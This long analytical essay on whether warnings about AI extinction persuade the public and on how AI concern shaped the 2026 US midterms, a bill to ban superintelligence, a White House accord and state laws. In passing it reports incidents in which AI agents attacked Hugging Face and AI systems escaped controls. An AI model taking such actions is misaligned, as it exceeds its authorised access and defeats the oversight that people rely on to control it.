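We can't draw conclusions about newsrooms, funders or legislators from the experiment. Readers can worry about two things at once, but front-page space and foundation budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and treats agenda setting, funding and regulators' attention as open questions. Arvind Narayanan, who had once believed the distraction argument, said when the results appeared that he had been wrong. His own impression was that advocacy groups hadn't been distracted either, because campaigners on safety and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work since 2023.

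### Single arguments and longer readings

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a much more casual test. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or largely disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again. In the main round of 500, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, for an average rise of about 1.3%. Roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

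One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents found it the third most compelling. Two of the real arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates, and the argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested that its text may have lowered respondents' estimates, which started at an average of 24%, by giving 5% as an example of what experts believe. With only about 45 people per argument, this ranking could easily change in a second test.

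In an early round, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Newspaper articles usually include a reply from someone who disagrees, so experiments with one-sided texts may overstate the effect of warnings in the news.

*Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's pilot study, reported far more impressive figures. 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after an average of three minutes with educational material, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But these participants reported their own change of mind, whereas AI Impacts compared answers from before and after. People who have just read a warning can guess which answer its author hopes for, so they may overstate how much their views changed.

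Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans more to read, mainly to test whether it matters if a text says that AI "thinks" and "makes decisions". It mostly doesn't seem to, at least within one session. To check that a text could change people's views at all, they gave another 100 participants a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They kept the 97 who passed a reading test.

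These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative, and lost some confidence that safety testing works. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which give how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for societal impact and 37 for safety testing. A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence is that views moved, but doesn't directly show how far. Under common assumptions, these factors imply an average shift of about 0.6 standard deviations for societal impact and a little over a third of one for safety testing (a standard deviation here is the typical spread in how much individuals changed). The shift on societal impact is fairly large for a single reading session.

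The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, although that question was closest to the packet's subject. Views on AI replacing human workers hardly moved. The Doomsday readers also had no control group who read nothing, and the questions on safety testing and loss of control were different before and after, so harder questions the second time could look like a loss of confidence. Only the question about societal impact stayed the same, which makes it the most trustworthy of the three results. It shows that frightening texts make people gloomier about AI in general.

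### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports listeners' estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

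The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two neighboring ranges, so the median moved up by one range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

These people had chosen to attend a talk with that title. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 (though the researchers' question didn't assume unimpeded development). The result therefore can't show how people who would never attend such a talk would react to it.

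About 180 people attended, and half of them are missing from the matched sample. Forty answered only the first survey, so their later estimates are unknown. If their estimates didn't change, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey falls from 6.4 points to 4.4. If they lowered their estimates by ten points, it falls to 1.3.

The study also had no control group. Some of the change could come from answering the same question twice, or from wanting to be polite to the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares report that the data fit an upward shift 3,734 times better than an even split between rises and falls. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but politeness could produce the same ratio. To separate politeness from a real change of mind, the organisers could have randomly assigned half of the registrants to a different science talk and asked them the same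 questions.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, going up by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two went down and none went up. This fits Soares's belief that many people haven't heard the argument. However, Kestin and Soares didn't ask about earlier familiarity until after the event, and someone who had just been persuaded may have concluded that they hadn't known much before.

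### What people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would get people to act. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs ranked first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

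This method is good at ranking messages, because respondents can't call everything important, but it can't show whether any message persuades people. Even the top-ranked message might persuade no one, and a message that ranks last could still persuade many of those who read it on its own. Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One message about an AI therapist scored so poorly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme, and a clumsy message about extinction could do the same to its theme.

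The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which both try to influence AI policy, and for Blue State, a campaign agency. They favoured concrete messages, and their test supported that preference. But they also reported that people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, seldom connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which is awkward for the researchers' plan.

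A similar problem could affect stories about individual children. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalised stories about policies unrelated to AI, found that some participants focused on the personal predicament and lost sight of the policy. Similarly, in Shanto Iyengar's research on American television news in the 1980s, viewers of stories about one poor person tended to hold the poor responsible for their poverty, while viewers of stories about poverty in general tended to blame society. A story about Adam Raine may lead parents to check their child's phone and never think about testing AI models.

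The most direct evidence on how to combine the two strategies comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message consultancy Engagious. It reports on focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Both scripts went from present problems to future catastrophe and then to regulation. The July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to take catastrophe seriously, which worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. The August script replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as fearmongering.

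Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no numbers, and there was no control group. The August script also changed in other ways, including the addition of an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the result fits with the AI Impacts test, in which expert opinion did poorly. ControlAI found that a list of famous names makes British lawmakers curious, but lawmakers may care more than the public about who else has signed.

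In July, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for safety tests and incident reports may therefore not need to mention extinction. This doesn't help MIRI much, because MIRI wants a worldwide halt, which was not one of the six measures.

### Fear and something to do about it

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly for health campaigns. In 1965, Howard Leventhal and colleagues at Yale gave students a booklet about tetanus. About 3% of the students who got only the booklet went to get vaccinated. Others also got a campus map with the health centre marked and advice on planning a visit, and about 28% of them went, although they presumably already knew where the health centre was. A more frightening booklet changed what students said they intended to do, but made little difference to how many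 went.

Kim Witte turned such findings into a theory in 1992. In her theory, people who feel threatened ask themselves whether anything would help and whether they could do it. If they answer yes to both, they act against the danger. Otherwise they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

The evidence for the strict version of this theory is mixed. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues found that threats changed behaviour only when people believed they could respond effectively. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a modest average effect in the intended direction, with no sign of backfiring. The effect was larger when the message also said what to do. Such advice therefore seems to help, but frightening messages may still have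 some effect without it.

Superintelligence is a hard case for any fear appeal. A tetanus injection protects the student who gets it, but a student who writes to a senator is in as much danger as before. Someone might accept the whole argument and still do nothing, because nothing they could do alone would make a noticeable difference. This would look like denial to a campaigner, and Trippenbach and colleagues don't include it among their barriers. For the same reason, saying that everyone will almost certainly die may discourage people from acting, if they conclude that it's too late to help. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to move away from stories in which harm is inevitable.

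Organised groups can answer part of this objection by asking for something that works if enough people do it, as MIRI did with its conditional march pledges. None of the experiments on AI warnings compared the same text with and without an effective action for readers to take, so the theory is untested on this subject.

### How long an effect lasts

Every result so far was measured in the same session as the message. No study of warnings about AI seems to have followed up with people months later. The best available guide is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which human persuaders and AI systems argued with people online about British policy issues. Human persuaders moved opinion by 7.3 percentage points at first, but after a median of ten months only 0.4 points remained. For AI, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9.

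These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes and gave people more to remember than five headlines would. If the 6.4-point rise at Harvard faded as the human persuaders' effect did, about a third of a point would remain by the following January. Changes in opinion about extinction may fade more slowly, since people have heard less that would return them to their earlier views, or faster, since little in daily life reminds them of the risk. Either way, one talk or article is unlikely to change anyone's mind for long unless it leads them to join a group or the news keeps reminding them.

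### What survives of the two strategies

Trippenbach and colleagues are probably right that extinction is a poor first message for getting the average American to act. There is less support for their explanation that reminders of death make people reject the message. If that were so, readers of extinction headlines should have become more sceptical, but they thought catastrophe somewhat more possible. The only clear shift towards scepticism came when AI Impacts printed counterarguments, which could explain the shift without any effect from reminders of death.

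Their claim about spillover is also unproven. People in the Engagious groups didn't find catastrophe believable when they heard only about present problems, even when famous executives vouched for it. They became convinced only after they heard about a real attack. Talking about jobs and children may make people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction, but campaigners would still have to give that warning.

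Soares's claim that people can hear about extinction without recoiling has held up fairly well. His claim about courage hasn't really been tested, because no experiment has compared a confident speaker with an embarrassed one who uses the same words. People who come to believe slightly more in a danger may still not demand a treaty. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who see more risk in AI are more likely to support slowing it down or banning some of it, but this correlation doesn't show that raising a person's sense of risk would change their view of a ban.

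### A trial that could decide

Researchers could randomly give people one of four texts of equal length:

| Text | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence could kill everyone, so governments should stop it | MIRI's plain speech |
| AI threatens jobs and children, so governments should regulate it | Trippenbach and colleagues' concrete harms |
| Present harms first, then the Hugging Face attack, then extinction | Whether the two work better together |
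| How translation software works | Control |

Half of each group would also read about one specific thing to do, with an example of when it worked. This would test the theory of fear appeals. Some people in every group should also see a sceptic's reply, as they would in a newspaper.

The main outcome should be an action, such as sending a message to their representative through a link that records it. Six months later, the researchers would contact everyone again, ask how likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years, and have them rank AI against other issues. Spillover is real if people who read about jobs and children have become more worried about superintelligence than the control group, but not if they write to their representatives only about chatbots.

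The trial would have to be large. If 1% of one text's readers wrote to a representative and 1.5% of another's did, researchers would need about 7,700 people per text to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, they would need about 23,500 per text. At the 0.1% rate, a sample the size of Trippenbach and colleagues' would include about one person who wrote.

Legislators need their own trial because they respond to different things than the public does. ControlAI has briefed more than 140 of them and could have randomly assigned them to hear about extinction or deepfakes first. With 70 in each group, the trial would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 33% signing after one version and 56% after the other.

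## Whether concern becomes votes and laws

American voters who expect AI to cause human extinction seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, reports that 25% held the belief without ranking AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Both figures are rough because the poll's percentages are rounded.

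Jain compares this to abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 showed that the change would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it took effect. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would give AI similar weight in elections. The magazine's poll came six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The midterm elections, nearly four months after the attack, were therefore a first, rough test of whether the summer's incidents were enough of a crisis to affect votes.

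### The exit polls

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The research company SSRS ran exit polls for a group of news organisations that included the main television networks and the Associated Press, according to Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026). In the national exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives the combined figures for five issues, from 79,668 respondents:

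| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| Iran war | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centres | 56% |

Voters could call all five issues major, so the 56% is weaker evidence of concern than it seems. The Cato Institute cites two polls in which people had to choose between issues. In an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, less than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and in a Gallup poll the subject ranked tenth of eleven, ahead of only climate change. These results are better evidence than the 56% of what decides most votes, although a minor issue can still sway someone who is otherwise undecided.

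In Ohio and Texas, the winning Democratic candidates for senator and governor made data centres central to their campaigns. Yet 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, about the same as nationally. The campaigns don't seem to have made the issue unusually important to voters there, though nobody knows what the figures would have been without them.

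### Two subjects in one question

Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled if it asks about two things and allows only one answer. Here are two invented electorates that would both produce the 56%:

| Main reason for answering "crucial" or "major" | Electorate A | Electorate B |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills, noise and water use | 40% | 10% |
| Jobs, children and other present harms | 14% | 16% |
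| Fear of superintelligence | 2% | 30% |

A candidate who promised to ban superintelligence could win a lot of votes in electorate B, but would do better to talk about electricity in electorate A. The exit poll doesn't show which electorate is closer to the real one, or what the 56% wanted. Some of them may have welcomed a data centre for the taxes it would pay.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* adds to the confusion by reporting that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, although the poll question was not about data centres alone. CBS also found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a data centre in their community, while those who think AI will help society are more open to one. Fear of AI could cause that opposition, but living near a noisy data centre could also turn people against AI, or distrust of technology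 companies could cause both. CBS's earlier polls found that doubts about local data centres came from their effects on the environment and resources.

Most Republicans told CBS that they opposed a data centre in their area, and most of them voted for Republican candidates anyway. At least for them, this opposition usually didn't outweigh party loyalty.

Voters could act on the issue directly in local ballot measures, and restrictions on data centres won in most places, though counts differ. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) cites a tracker that found about 45 measures, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. The Cato Institute adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while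 others only changed zoning or required approval.

Landes attributes these votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. That is plausible, because the measures would do little about superintelligence. A company that can't build in one county can build in the next one or abroad, which helps people who live beside the original site a great deal but does almost nothing for people who fear extinction.

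### Money for and against regulation

In American elections, a super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Stan and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe these four races:

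| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Valerie Foushee's House seat, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Foushee | Foushee won |
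| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz in the primary | Moskowitz won |

The New York result seems to be only a partial victory for the industry. Leading the Future defeated Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and his loss could discourage other legislators. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost despite spending almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

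In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The nickname may have helped, but Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas that night for the first time since 1932, so a wider swing toward the party could explain her win.

Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, where most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by the other network. A simpler explanation is that Republicans in general did badly that year.

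The spending is also weak evidence of how voters respond to arguments about AI, because they seldom heard any. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI. The networks evidently expected other subjects to win more votes. Some smaller groups did advertise about AI, and one backed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. El-Sayed wanted a ban on superintelligence and called AI the most important issue of the election. However, he tied AI to jobs and affordability, so people could have voted for him because they were worried about wages.

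### Competing readings of the result

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in *TIME*, reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, while groups favouring fast AI development struggled to turn money into victories. Bores told Miller and colleagues that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry is "kryptonite for a campaign". The Cato Institute thinks AI was on many voters' minds but not a defining issue for many of them. Neither Bores nor Cato is neutral, since Bores lost a race in which the industry spent millions against him and Cato opposes broad AI regulation.

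Republicans mostly blamed their defeat on things other than AI. The Republican strategist Scott Jennings blamed petrol prices, which rose during the year as Trump's approval fell. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) quotes him and lists four causes, none of them AI: the Iran war, the cost of living, immigration enforcement and corruption. Strategists in both parties told Reuters that loyal Democrats had turned out in large numbers and that independents had favoured the Democrats.

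These accounts can all be partly right. Prices could explain the national result while data centres moved some votes in Ohio. The swings between elections fit a broad cause better than a narrow one, since voters under 30 moved 35 points towards the Democrats, suburban voters 20 and rural voters 11. Young Americans' greater pessimism about AI would not by itself explain the suburban and rural swings, whereas prices could, because nearly everyone buys petrol and groceries.

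### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders deliberately linked data centres to catastrophe. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. Voters who only wanted to stop the construction could support the bill, and Sanders would gain a way to force a vote on AI safety.

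On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, said in a statement that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

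*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. News reports describe it more narrowly, as AI that surpasses people in most fields. The summary's broader definition would also cover AGI, which several companies are openly trying to build soon.

The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. This pause would take effect much sooner than the ban. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system in the meantime, and companies couldn't deploy the ones they hadn't yet released. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice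 that threshold, so the pause would stop work on every leading model. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face forced dissolution.

In December 2026 both versions were still in committee. They will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce them again. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". But Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, which is unlikely, an override would still need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the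 Senate.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday). The accord of 29 September follows the same approach. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company promised four things:

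1. to monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems;
2. to give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
3. to have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
4. to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

The first promise closely fits the summer's incidents, and the third resembles what Amodei had proposed two weeks earlier. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and outsiders may be unable to compare the results. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories did write that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

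On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January deadline. Journalists can check whether the companies keep these promises, but no law requires them to.

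### Congress and the states after the election

Democrats don't yet agree on how to handle AI in the new Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdiction. Lawmakers from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

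The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting, may be the bill to watch. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would expand incident reporting, require audits where AI helps build new AI with little human involvement, and override only weaker state laws. It doesn't ban anything, and Trahan's Republican co-author hasn't accepted the changes.

The states have gone further than Congress. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over the last two state sessions, by the Cato Institute's count, though most bills never become law. Three laws show the range:

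| State law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Discrimination by software in decisions such as hiring and lending | Passed, then postponed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar duties to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

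All three states passed these laws before the incidents of 2026, so the incidents can't have prompted them. None of the laws bans building superintelligence.

Trump has tried to limit such laws. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI rules that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls inconsistent and costly. But a president can't repeal a state law, and the order relied partly on Justice Department lawsuits. As of July, a White House framework that would override state AI laws was still only a proposal (AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*). Congress has been reluctant to go along. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Democrats have since won a majority of governorships and full control of six more states,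 which makes further state laws more likely.

### Italy: the same worry under different law

Italians were as worried about AI as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey, yet the two countries have different rules, so concern does not reliably produce regulation. Italy is bound by the European Union's AI Act, and Aletihad (2026) contrasts the Act's binding duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, with the voluntary American approach. The Italian parliament also passed a national law in September 2025 that, among other things, punishes harmful deepfakes.

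Italian fear of AI doesn't explain the difference well, because work on the AI Act began before ChatGPT existed and EU institutions tend to regulate new products early. The EU has since weakened the rules in one respect by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. South Korea fits even less well with the idea that public concern produces laws. Its people were far less worried than Americans or Italians, but a broad national AI law took effect there in January 2026. These three countries show that institutions and economic plans can matter more than concern, though they can't show that concern has no effect on law.

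### Evidence that would link concern to a policy

At the next election, pollsters could split the question, randomly asking a third of voters about data centres, a third about AI and jobs, and a third about losing control of AI. With a sample as large as November's, each third would have more than 26,000 people. That would be enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point, or somewhat more because exit polls interview people in clusters. Pollsters should also ask what voters want done, since the answer "major factor" doesn't distinguish supporters from opponents.

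Showing that voters' concern influenced a law is harder. Officials mostly cite events when they explain what they did. Sanders's office said that recent incidents in which AI systems escaped controls made his bill necessary (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Ten House members from both parties cited similar incidents when they asked for faster votes on AI bills (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). If an attack frightens voters and legislators at the same time, concern and legislation will rise together even if legislators never look at a poll.

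Researchers could partly separate the two by comparing members of Congress from the same party. All of them heard about Hugging Face, but their voters weren't equally worried. If it was mainly members from the more worried districts who started sponsoring bills after July, voters probably had some influence. Local data centres and AI companies' offices would complicate the comparison, because they affect both opinion and donations.

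An experiment would be more convincing, and political scientists have run a similar one. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a plan for spending the state's budget surplus, then sent half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, which suggests that legislators often don't know what voters think and will act on it when they find out.

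Someone could run a similar experiment in 2027 if Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill. One group of House members would learn how many of their constituents support a ban on superintelligence. A second group would also learn how few of their constituents rank AI among their top issues. A third would receive no information. If only the first group became more likely to sponsor the bill, that would mean public support influences legislators, but they discount it once they know how little it affects votes.
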